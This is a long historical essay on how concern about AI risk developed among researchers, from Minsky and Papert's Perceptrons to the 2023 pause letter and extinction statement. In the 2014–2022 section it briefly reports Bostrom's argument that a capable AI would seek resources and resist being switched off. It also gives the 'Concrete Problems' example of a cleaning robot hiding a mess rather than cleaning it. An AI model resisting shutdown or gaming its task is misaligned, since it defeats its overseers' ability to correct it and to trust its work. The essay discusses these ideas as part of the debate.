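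The perceptron classified images by how much they overlapped, so it could not recognise a square that had moved to an entirely new position, as Rosenblatt acknowledged in print. Minsky, a former schoolmate, argued with him at conferences. In 1963 Minsky began working with the mathematician Seymour Papert on a theory of what such machines could not do, partly, Papert later acknowledged, to stop money and effort going into the approach. They published the results in 1969 as *Perceptrons*.

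The usual illustration of their argument is "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Take a single unit with inputs x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The unit multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂ and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold θ:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ.

With both weights at 1 and a threshold of 1.5, the unit computes "and", because only two active inputs add up to more than 1.5. To compute XOR, it would have to meet four conditions:

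- Both inputs off, unit off: 0 ≤ θ
- Only the first on, unit on: w₁ > θ
- Only the second on, unit on: w₂ > θ
- Both on, unit off: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least zero, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than θ, which contradicts the last condition. Therefore no weights satisfy all the conditions, and training can't find any that do.

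Adding a "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are on, and it connects to the output with a weight of −2. The inputs also connect directly to the output with weights of 1, and the output's threshold is 0.5. The output switches on when one input is on, because its total is 1, but stays off when both are on, because its total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

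Minsky and Papert's theorems covered a more powerful machine. Their perceptron had a layer of fixed detectors, each connected to some of the points in an image, followed by one layer of adjustable weights. It could compute XOR if one detector received both inputs. XOR is the two-point case of telling whether the number of active points in an image is odd or even, and they proved that this task requires at least one detector connected to every point. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, the detectors must be connected to more points as the image grows, and to many hundreds for an image of 100 by 100. The perceptron's appeal was that it combined many small local observations, but that was not enough for these two tasks, which an ordinary computer program could do easily.

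The basic limitation was already familiar to people who worked on neural networks. A 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins had used XOR to explain it, and noted that networks with more layers could compute any such function. But nobody knew how to train those layers. Bernard Widrow, who led a group at Stanford, told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Minsky and Papert gave their "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron to more layers would be "sterile", but they had not proved this, and they called it an important problem to find out whether they were right. Many researchers nevertheless took the book as proof that the whole approach had failed.

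### How the verdict took hold and fell

Symbolic AI grew during the 1970s, and a few people kept working on neural networks. Triple Ampersand (2020) describes a common but mistaken belief that the book led to an "AI winter", a decade and a half without AI research.

The three main neural network groups were also in trouble before 1969. Widrow's group turned to antennas and telephone lines in about 1965, because its methods worked well there. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money a year or so later and hired one of Minsky's former students to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. Rosenblatt carried on, but a former Navy official recalled that he had failed to attract larger grants well before the book appeared. But Minsky had been making his criticisms in public for years, so they may have done some of their damage before he published them.

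Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people also can't tell at a glance whether a large number of dots is odd or even, and that the single-layer machine was only a first step. Few neural network researchers were left to take up his argument, and Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argued that the negative verdict on neural networks prevailed because symbolic AI had gained institutions, funding and authority. His interviews support much of this, but he started from the view that evidence alone never ends a scientific controversy, so he could hardly have concluded that it ended this one. Widrow said he left the field because he couldn't train the networks. Later researchers who took the verdict on trust behaved more like people in an informational cascade.

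The verdict probably delayed the work that corrected it. In the 1970s Paul Werbos worked out a way to train networks with hidden layers, but he met resistance when he tried to apply it to neural networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a similar method, called back-propagation. It measures the error in the network's output, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed, and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. In 1988 Minsky and Papert wrote in a new edition of their book that little had changed, but this time they failed to persuade most people.

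Neural networks became respectable again, though many researchers later lost interest a second time. Then in 2012 a network built by Hinton and two of his students won a major image recognition contest. The right answer was missing from its top five guesses for 15% of the images, compared with 26% for the runner-up. In the slides *Intelligence Explosion*, the computer scientist Bart Selman observed that the core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. He added that the field had not predicted the advance.

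If Selman is right, researchers who gave up on neural networks in 1970 didn't miss much in the short run, because no computer of the time could have run a modern one. Like Rutherford, they mistook a good argument against one kind of machine for an argument against every related kind.

### The Asilomar panel of 2009

Three years before that contest, the field's main professional society took a position on AI risk. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had set up a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including the prominent AI researchers Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Sebastian Thrun and Andrew Ng. The list does not include Hinton or anyone known mainly for warning about AI. Members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met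 in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering.

That August, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They wrote that members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". Members still wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce surprises. Some also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could work out how likely one was. The group that discussed these questions suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and drawing attention back to shorter-term problems.

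It is hard to see how the panel could assure the public that an intelligence explosion was unlikely if researchers still had to define one before estimating its probability. Horvitz and Selman referred to the "overall comfort of scientists" but didn't explain it. The closest they came was saying that AI scientists themselves found progress somewhat disappointing. Slow progress is a reason to think that superhuman machines are far off, but it is little evidence of whether people could control them.

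The panel's terms of reference had cited Good's paper, but the interim report associated the worry with futurists, novelists and film-makers. A researcher who privately shared the worry would have learned that eminent colleagues connected it with science fiction. But nothing suggests that the members were hiding such fears themselves. Selman later recalled that the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist to the panel, which matches what the chairs wrote at the time. The chairs published no vote or individual opinions, so readers can't tell from the report how many members disagreed.

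Yampolskiy cites the panel as an example of "AI risk denial", by which he means rejecting any concern about AI, even about systems already in use. This is unfair, because the panel asked for research on unexpected behaviour and warned that criminals might one day build malware that learned about its victims, though the chairs knew of no such attempt at the time.

Both chairs later took the question more seriously. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) listed loss of control among 18 suggested topics for a new programme at Stanford, though he still expected delays in using AI to be the bigger problem. Selman reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds within five years of the panel, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. This progress was much stronger evidence about how soon powerful AI might arrive than about whether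 people would lose control of it.

### Predictions about elites

A year before Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared, Muehlhauser (2013) asked in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* whether political and business leaders could be trusted to deal with AI risk. The argument for hope, whose structure he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman, was that visible signs would probably precede human-level AI, elites would respond with safety measures, and the measures would work. Muehlhauser was not convinced. He put the chance of no visible signs at more than 10%, thought that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and expected their measures to fall short.

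That June, Muehlhauser's *Elites and AI* (2013) collected other people's opinions on the same question. Most came from people who already took AI risk seriously, and few came from people with political power. He warned that the sample was not representative.

Some of these expectations can now be checked. The visible signs did appear, as AI systems improved in public for years. This is consistent with Muehlhauser's estimate, because an event with a chance of a little over 10% usually doesn't happen. Paul Christiano, one of the optimists in the collection, expected governments and researchers to become more concerned as powerful AI approached. They have, as the 2026 White House accord shows. He also expected economic incentives to keep control problems from getting too far ahead of solutions. His 2026 warning about loss of control suggests he has become less confident about that.

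The cryptographer Wei Dai thought that elites might scramble at the last minute to slow AI down and find ways to control it, but that this would probably be too late. By 2026 many researchers wanted a slowdown, but the companies that signed the accord kept building. The economist James Miller expected the United States and China to be tempted to race, each fearing that the other would get there first. People who now oppose a slowdown often give that reason. It is too early to test either Dai's view that such efforts would come too late or the hopeful claim that safety measures will be enough.

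In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, Muehlhauser (2014) wrote that the study of AI risk might be where research on chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer, was by 1980, shortly before the problem turned out to be easier than pessimists feared. Or it might be where climate research was in 1975, when a few scientists had assembled an initial case but there was no consensus. Governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons in 1987, seven years after his 1980 comparison point. Twelve years after he wrote, AI researchers still disagree about how serious the danger is, which fits the climate comparison better.

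## How worry about AI became respectable among researchers, 2014 to 2022

When Muehlhauser compared AI risk to the climate science of 1975, few leading AI researchers had publicly warned that people might lose control of AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, was the main exception. He had raised the subject on a conference panel in 2013. By 2022, researchers at Google and OpenAI were publishing work on keeping AI systems under control, and a PhD student could specialise in it.

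### From a philosopher's book to an open letter

In April 2014 Russell published an article with three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it, and its long-term effects on "whether it can be controlled at all".

In the summer of 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, about machines far more capable than the best human minds in almost every field. He argued that a machine could be very good at achieving its goals without sharing human values. Almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. Nobody knew how to specify everything people care about in a form a machine could follow. If the machine also improved itself quickly, as I. J. Good had suggested, people might get only one chance to set its goals correctly. Bostrom did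 not claim that such machines would be built soon.

Brundage (2015), reviewing Nick Bostrom's book for *Futures*, wrote that earlier work on long-term AI risk had mostly appeared in conference papers, edited volumes and journalism, and that Bostrom had substantially raised the standard. Edward Geist, reviewing it for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was less impressed. He called it "an astonishing book with an alarming thesis", but thought the history of AI research gave little support to the idea of runaway self-improvement.

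Elon Musk recommended the book that August, and in October he compared building AI to "summoning the demon". Bill Gates also endorsed it, and said in January 2015 that he did not understand why some people were not concerned.

In the same month the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had helped found, held a private conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI. The institute then published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" while avoiding "potential pitfalls". The letter did not mention extinction, although a longer document attached to it discussed loss of control. Yann LeCun signed, as did Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical panel of 2009. Thousands of others also signed, and Musk gave $10 million for research.

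Someone who thought a catastrophe almost impossible could sign this letter, since nearly everyone wants machines to do what their users intend, and a signature was therefore weak evidence of worry. But the mild wording probably helped make researchers more comfortable discussing the subject. A researcher who had never mentioned it to colleagues could now see that the heads of famous laboratories thought it deserved some work, and could assume that those colleagues had seen this too.

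Later that year, the blogger Scott Alexander responded to a published list of sceptical AI researchers with a list of worried ones in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on Slate Star Codex. He included only prestigious researchers who had made strong statements, so his list shows that such people existed but not how common they were. He also doubted that the two camps disagreed much. As he read them, both wanted a few capable people to start working on the problem, and neither wanted to panic or ban AI research.

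### Whether it was a respectability cascade

In a May 2021 post, Alexander described how a taboo opinion can gain acceptance through what he called a respectability cascade. The opinion is already fairly common, but respectable people can't voice it. The first people to voice it have little reputation to lose. Others attack them, but they survive, which encourages slightly more respectable people to speak, and so on until the opinion carries little stigma. Alexander gave atheism and gay rights as examples. The archive page *respectability cascade* quotes his account.

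Worry about AI seems to have become respectable as people with more standing took it up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has no university degree, had been writing about the danger since the early 2000s. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom came next, followed by a Nobel laureate and two of the world's richest men, including Elon Musk. Then the head of Facebook's AI laboratory signed an open letter. Musk, at least, was reacting directly to Bostrom's book.

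The theory doesn't explain the people who spoke earlier as well. Turing and Wiener were about as respectable as scientists get, but few AI researchers followed them in speaking out. Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* mentions an influential 2000 essay in which Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun, called superintelligent robots a threat to human survival. No comparable series of endorsements followed that essay either. Russell, the most eminent of the AI researchers who spoke out early, began before Bostrom's book appeared, so he wasn't waiting for it to make the subject safe to discuss.

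Respectability also depends on the audience. Hawking was probably the most famous scientist alive, but he had never worked on AI. David Krueger, who was entering machine learning at the time, recalls that people around him dismissed even Russell as belonging to "good old fashioned AI", meaning the approaches that came before machine learning, which had been gaining ground since the 1990s. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2014, thought that Hawking's article had a negligible effect and Musk's remarks a huge one. If he was right, fame or money may have mattered more than scientific standing.

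Meanwhile AI was improving. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, years earlier than many specialists had expected. Researchers who became more worried because of such results would have spoken up in much the same order as researchers who were already worried but were waiting until it was acceptable to say so.

The worry that became respectable was also narrower than Bostrom's argument. In June 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI and several universities published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which used everyday machines such as a cleaning robot to describe the difficulties. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it. It might try something dangerous while learning, or fail in a building unlike the one where it trained. Someone also had to supervise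 it without watching it constantly. An engineer can work on these problems without believing that AI threatens humanity. X, Google's research laboratory, told the White House that they were the right challenges to keep in mind, according to MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

Russell's book, *Human Compatible*, appeared in 2019. Bostrom had openly presented his warning as strange, but Alexander wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* that Russell had somehow made the risk "not sound weird", and that he could imagine his own mother nodding along.

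### Mars, Stanford and the White House

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known reply to people worried about AI in February 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he didn't work on "overpopulation on the planet Mars". It might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he didn't know how to work on it productively now. He repeated the comparison in 2016 (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*) and again in 2017. He thought job losses were more pressing.

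Ng also gave a technical reason. Translation programs had been trained on far more English and Chinese than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they translated worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. His observation was sound, and AI systems still need much more text than people do. But companies were able to supply vast amounts of text and computing power. Researchers also found better network designs, though these did not make machines learn as efficiently as people.

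Ng's comparison with Mars would be a good reason to ignore the risk if human-level AI were centuries away and nobody could do anything useful about it yet. Yampolskiy replied to such arguments that safety methods might take longer to develop than the AI. A Mars colony would also fill up slowly and in plain sight, whereas Bostrom worried that a machine might improve too fast for anyone to respond.

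LeCun took a middle position. In remarks summarized in a March 2015 forum discussion, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, he said that human-level AI was not near but would raise important issues when it was, and that people should talk about those issues but not yet act on them.

In September 2016 a panel of 17 specialists published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the first report of the Stanford programme that Horvitz had started. Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and added that nobody had developed machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own. According to an article on the website gotcha!, Russell agreed that the threat was not imminent but wondered if the report was too rosy, and Tegmark objected to its doubts that superhuman robots were possible.

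The White House published its own report on 12 October. The report described a "broad chasm" between existing AI and general AI, another name for AGI, and agreed with "the current consensus of the private-sector expert community" that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". It argued that long-term fears should have little effect on policy, because the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with existing safety and security problems, and fund some longer-term research.

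That argument works only if there is plenty of time. If general AI were five years away, a government that believed the fears would presumably do more than fund research.

The public submissions that MIRI selected show where some of this confidence came from. AAAI, the field's main professional society, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and complained about prominent people from "non-AI disciplines". The US Chamber of Commerce said that fears of rogue AI misunderstood what AI was. But AAAI also asked for a new discipline of safety engineering, and for the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of some automated decisions. A respondent from Boeing thought that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". The White House report itself cited a survey in which half the researchers thought general AI at least 50% likely by 2040,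 then 24 years away.

In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) suspected that officials knowingly understated AI's importance to avoid alarming people. If he was right, this was preference falsification by a government.

As of December 2026, the forecast of "at least decades" has not been proved wrong, since two decades from the report end in October 2036. But the reasoning behind it now looks much weaker. The report said that attempts to build general AI by broadening narrow systems had made little headway, yet single language models now write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions, and several heads of AI companies expect general AI within a few years. Researchers had told the White House to watch for three signs: a robot that could do every household chore as well as a person, one method that could replace several, and systems that could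 apply what they learned in one area to another. Language models have made a lot of progress towards the last two, but no robot can yet do all the housework.

Ng's estimate of "hundreds of years" now looks much less accurate than the White House's. The Stanford panel made a safer claim, because a threat that was not imminent in 2016 could still be serious ten years later.

### What 80 computer scientists said about superintelligence

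Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and sat on the Stanford panel, thought newspapers were exaggerating the danger. In March 2016 he had AAAI send an anonymous survey question to 193 of its fellows, who are accomplished senior researchers. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 replied. None chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose never.

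Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, with a headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He combined the last two groups and wrote that 92.5% put superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He also printed comments from respondents, one of whom called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and the "Donald Trump" of AI. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* repeats that comment.

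Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the survey had not asked whether AI was a threat. Russell had taken part and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unconcerned. They pointed out that Etzioni's headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They compared his reasoning to ignoring climate change because the worst of it is more than 25 years away.

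They preferred a survey that Bostrom had used in *Superintelligence*. It went to the 100 most cited AI researchers, and 29 answered. More than half of the 29 saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. This survey did ask about harm, but the sample was small, and "on balance bad" covers much more than catastrophe. Still, the researchers answered before the book appeared, so their answers are some evidence that unease was already fairly common, as a respectability cascade requires.

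Dafoe and Russell were right about Etzioni's headline, because a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive can't show that people consider it harmless. Etzioni's data do support the narrower claim that few of the senior researchers who answered expected it soon, and Dafoe and Russell did not dispute this. But they quoted Rutherford's "moonshine" remark somewhat carelessly, leaving out his qualification that he was speaking of present means.

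Etzioni apologised to Bostrom for the Trump comment, and Bostrom accepted. Etzioni was never as dismissive as the headline suggested. In 1994 he and a colleague published a paper calling for research on how to keep software agents from causing harm, and he told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years or more. None of the fellows expected superintelligence within ten years, and they were right about that period, which ended in March 2026. Most also expected none in the fifteen years after that, and they could still be right.

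### Waiting for a fire alarm

President Obama discussed Bostrom's book with *Wired* in October 2016. He thought it was prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general AI approaching. If it was three or five decades away, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would be able to see it coming and figure it out.

A year later, Yudkowsky argued that they probably wouldn't. He started from the smoke-filled room experiment, in which people stayed in their seats because nobody else seemed worried. A fire alarm, he wrote, works mainly by making it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable, so nobody has to risk looking foolish. He thought no event before the arrival of general AI would do the same for researchers.

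Yudkowsky's main reason was that experts often can't see a breakthrough coming even when it is close. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew. Fermi's doubts about a chain reaction were another example. Yudkowsky also thought that people who promised to worry once AI reached some milestone seldom named the milestone, and would find reasons to stay calm when AI reached it.

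He had tried this at a conference, where members of a panel had said that general AI was decades away. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one mentioned a robot emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another chose Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Programs were scoring 50–60%, little better than guessing, and the panellist was confident they would not reach 80–90% in that time. They reached 90% in 2019, shortly after the two years had passed.

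In 2020 Etzioni offered the kind of list that Yudkowsky had said was missing. A forum post, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, summarises his warning signs, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine. They included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, programs that could decide for themselves what problem to learn, and limited tests of conversation such as Winograd schemas. Programs had already scored 90% on the schemas, and few people changed their minds about general AI because of it, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. But the lack of alarm was partly reasonable, because a milestone that seems to require general intelligence may turn out not to. The researchers who reported the score suspected that programs were exploiting accidental patterns in the questions.

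Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, replied to Yudkowsky in 2021. She thought he had made too much of both the smoke experiment and fire alarms. People often ignore alarms, and they often leave burning buildings without one, because they smell smoke or somebody tells them to go. Fear of embarrassment is only one possible reason for staying put. Groups also deal with uncertain dangers all the time without a single event that settles the matter. If she was right, many small changes could together prompt people to act as an alarm would, and worried people could do something more useful than wait for an alarm or despair of getting one.

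Events up to 2022 gave some support to both Grace and Yudkowsky. As Grace's view would suggest, researchers became freer to discuss AI risk without any single event making it acceptable. But Yudkowsky wanted people to act on the danger, and most of the field had only agreed that a few colleagues might investigate it.

### What it cost to raise the subject

Krueger recalls telling strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They said that was cool and described their own research. When he asked if they were worried, they said not really. By about 2016, people rarely mocked him, but he felt they treated him like a cult member whose beliefs it would be impolite to discuss.

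A researcher who had worked in a large technology company's AI lab wrote that raising AI risks was a faux pas even at lunch. Colleagues found it distracting, and rude because it implied their work might be harmful. It could also mark the speaker as one of "those LessWrong people", whom many of them disliked for unrelated political reasons. Alexander describes a related process in Astral Codex Ten's *Give Up Seventy Percent Of The Way Through The Hyperstitious Slur Cascade*. Once a word or opinion becomes associated with a disreputable group, others avoid it. Soon hardly anyone outside the group uses the word or voices the opinion, and the association becomes accurate.

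In 2022 Bensinger tried to explain why good conversations about general AI spread so slowly in machine learning. In his account, worried researchers usually didn't tell colleagues, for fear of sounding like outsiders or seeming to attack the field. Researchers also wanted to play up what AI might do so that their work sounded important, but to play it down so that it sounded serious. According to Bensinger, many dealt with this conflict by talking vaguely about distant benefits such as curing cancer. He thought salaries were only a small part of the explanation, since researchers could discuss the subject without quitting.

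This is close to pluralistic ignorance, but all three accounts come from people who thought the danger was real and wanted to know why others didn't. Krueger gave his from memory, about ten years later. The polite replies he got from strangers don't show whether they were hiding their worry or had considered the question and were not worried.

There is some evidence that the stigma of worrying about AI was weakening. In 2017, Matthew Rahtz, a newcomer to AI, wrote about his "persistent sense of unease" in *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?*, which appeared in a newsletter of the field's other large professional society. But outsiders still seldom engaged with the argument. Aaronson's *Book Review* (2019) praised Tom Chivers's book about the rationalists as nearly the only one by an outsider to ask whether their ideas were true, instead of how odd or offensive they were.

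Other people did engage with the argument and found it weak. Michael Page, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, said that nobody had laid out the case clearly enough, and that anyone who claims a technology will kill everyone should meet a high standard of proof. Bensinger answered that good introductions already existed, and that people who build a machine have some responsibility to check their own work, so they should be somewhat more willing to investigate more serious risks. One commenter who worked in automated trading had read the standard arguments and was not convinced. He thought they were popular among people who discussed AI risk mainly because people who believed them were more likely to join the discussion. Much of the writing started from thought experiments, and he wanted arguments that started from real systems. In his own industry, programs acted very quickly and with little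 supervision, but firms strictly limited what the programs could do.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a broader attack in a 2016 talk. He argued that a much more intelligent creature may still fail to control a less intelligent one, and gave the example of a person trying to put a cat in a carrier. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) identifies two of his other concerns, that talk of distant dangers distracts people from present misuse of AI and that people have for centuries expected the world to be transformed soon. Those failed predictions are a good reason to ask for strong evidence, but they can't show that a particular prediction is wrong. The cat example is a weaker objection because, although cats win some struggles with their owners, people still decide where cats live and whether they breed.

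Sceptics also helped make the subject disreputable. Yampolskiy collected the names they used for AI safety researchers and their ideas, including "AI weenies", "fearmongers" and "nerd Apocalypse". He also reports that senior researchers contacted the people who wrote a paper on deliberately malicious AI because they feared it could hurt the field's funding. But Yampolskiy himself began calling opponents "AI risk deniers" in 2015 and compared them to people who reject climate science, which gave anyone with honest doubts about the argument a reason to keep quiet around him too.

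By 2022, deference had also become a problem among people worried about AI. Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that catastrophe was almost certain. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* acknowledges that this frightened many readers, who reasonably gave weight to someone who had thought about the subject for so long, but argues that his record of predictions did not justify so much trust.

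## The open letters of 2023 and the rival accounts of AI risk

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, the following March. Anyone with an internet connection could now ask a machine to write essays and computer code. By the end of May 2023, thousands of people had signed a letter asking companies to pause training of anything stronger than GPT-4, and the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk from AI with that of nuclear war.

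### Six hundred words and twenty-two

The Future of Life Institute, which had published a mild open letter in 2015, released *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in late March 2023. The new letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. During the pause, the laboratories were to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI-generated material, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Its main reason was that nobody, including the people who built these systems, could "understand, predict, or reliably control" them.

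By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical Asilomar panel of 2009, signed too, but few people from the leading AI companies did. Someone had shared the letter online before its planned release, and pranksters added fake signatures. These included LeCun's and that of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the institute acknowledged that some of the real signatories disagreed with parts of the letter.

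The Center for AI Safety published the second statement on 30 May, on its *Statement on AI Risk* page. In 22 words, it states that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no argument, probability, date or request to anyone in particular. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, as did Hinton, Bengio, Bill Gates and Eric Horvitz, the other chair of the 2009 panel. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and that no leader of Meta had signed.

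The organisers of the first letter wanted companies to stop doing something, while those of the second wrote openly that they wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. In their forum announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they said they hoped the letter would bring the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice in public without seeming extreme.

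### How a sentence without an argument can work

In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". He said many others had told him of their concerns in private, and that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. If he was right, the field was in pluralistic ignorance, and a public list of signatories could end it without changing anyone's mind about AI.

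In a hypothetical laboratory of 100 researchers, 60 privately think the danger deserves more attention. Five of them say so regardless of what others think. The other 55 will speak once they are sure that 20 colleagues agree with them, but they have heard only five, so they keep quiet. Then a public statement appears, signed by 25 of the laboratory's researchers. The other worried researchers can see the names and know that their colleagues can see them too, so all 60 can now speak, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

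The first 25 names are the hardest to get, since each of those people has the same reason to wait. An organiser can solve this by collecting signatures privately and publishing them together, so that no signatory's name has to appear alone. Roose reported that the statement went first to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and then reached the major AI companies, where some employees signed.

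Keeping the statement short also helped. If a letter makes six demands, and each independently puts off a fifth of the people who share the underlying worry, only about 26% of those who share it (0.8⁶) will accept all six. Hendrycks told Roose that he had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would have diluted the message.

But as with the open letter of 2015, a signature on such a broad sentence reveals little about what the signer believes. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign. People who saw the names of Hinton and Bengio first may have deferred to them, so the several hundred signatures can't be treated as independent judgements. Hendrycks's claim about private worry is also hard to check, since people who confide in the head of an AI safety group are not a random sample of the field.

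The statement probably made it safer to talk about extinction at work, because a researcher at OpenAI or DeepMind who did so was now repeating something the chief executive had signed. But an employee who thought the danger was exaggerated now had to contradict the chief executive to say so.

### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May, between the two letters, *The New York Times* reported that Hinton had left Google, where he had worked part-time for a decade. He had not signed the pause letter. Hinton had helped to develop the methods behind ChatGPT, so sceptics could not easily dismiss him as they could Stephen Hawking, for being a physicist, or Russell, for belonging to an older school of AI.

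Hinton had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain, according to MIT Sloan. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. One of his reasons was the way digital networks can share what they learn. People can pass on what they learn only slowly, by explaining it, while identical copies of a network can each study different material and then copy the changes in their connections to one another. Another Fortune (2023) article quotes him comparing this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. He also feared that people would use AI to do harm and that nobody could prevent it.

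The point about copying is a good reason to think machines could come to know far more than any person. It is weaker evidence that they would pursue harmful goals or that people could not control them.

Hinton said he had left so that he could speak freely. Some readers thought he wanted to attack Google, but Truth or Fiction reports that he replied that the company had "acted very responsibly". By his own account his opinion was recent, so he had not been hiding it for decades. But he told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had been unable to sleep for months, which suggests that he worried for a while before he spoke.

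Hinton's resignation was a costly signal, an act that people believe because someone who didn't mean it would lose too much by doing it. He gave up a prestigious job, though at 75 he had less to lose than a younger colleague. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei gave up nothing by signing, and they kept building AI. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Goudarzi (2023) asked why anyone would keep releasing and improving a technology that frightened them so much.

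### The charge that fear served the companies

The first reference in the pause letter was "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Within days, four of the people who wrote that paper rejected the letter. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) argued that the harms of AI come from what people and companies do with it. On this view, talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts the blame from the company to the machine. It also oversells the product by making software that predicts text seem like a new form of life.

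Gebru and colleagues wrote that companies were taking artists' work without permission and exposing low-paid workers to traumatic material that had to be filtered out of AI systems, while governments were using automated surveillance against migrants. They argued that these people should have a say in the rules, and that academics who depended on Silicon Valley for money should not decide for them. They also rejected the idea that society must adapt to a race already under way, because companies were choosing to race for profit and regulation could change those choices. They wanted laws to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products did.

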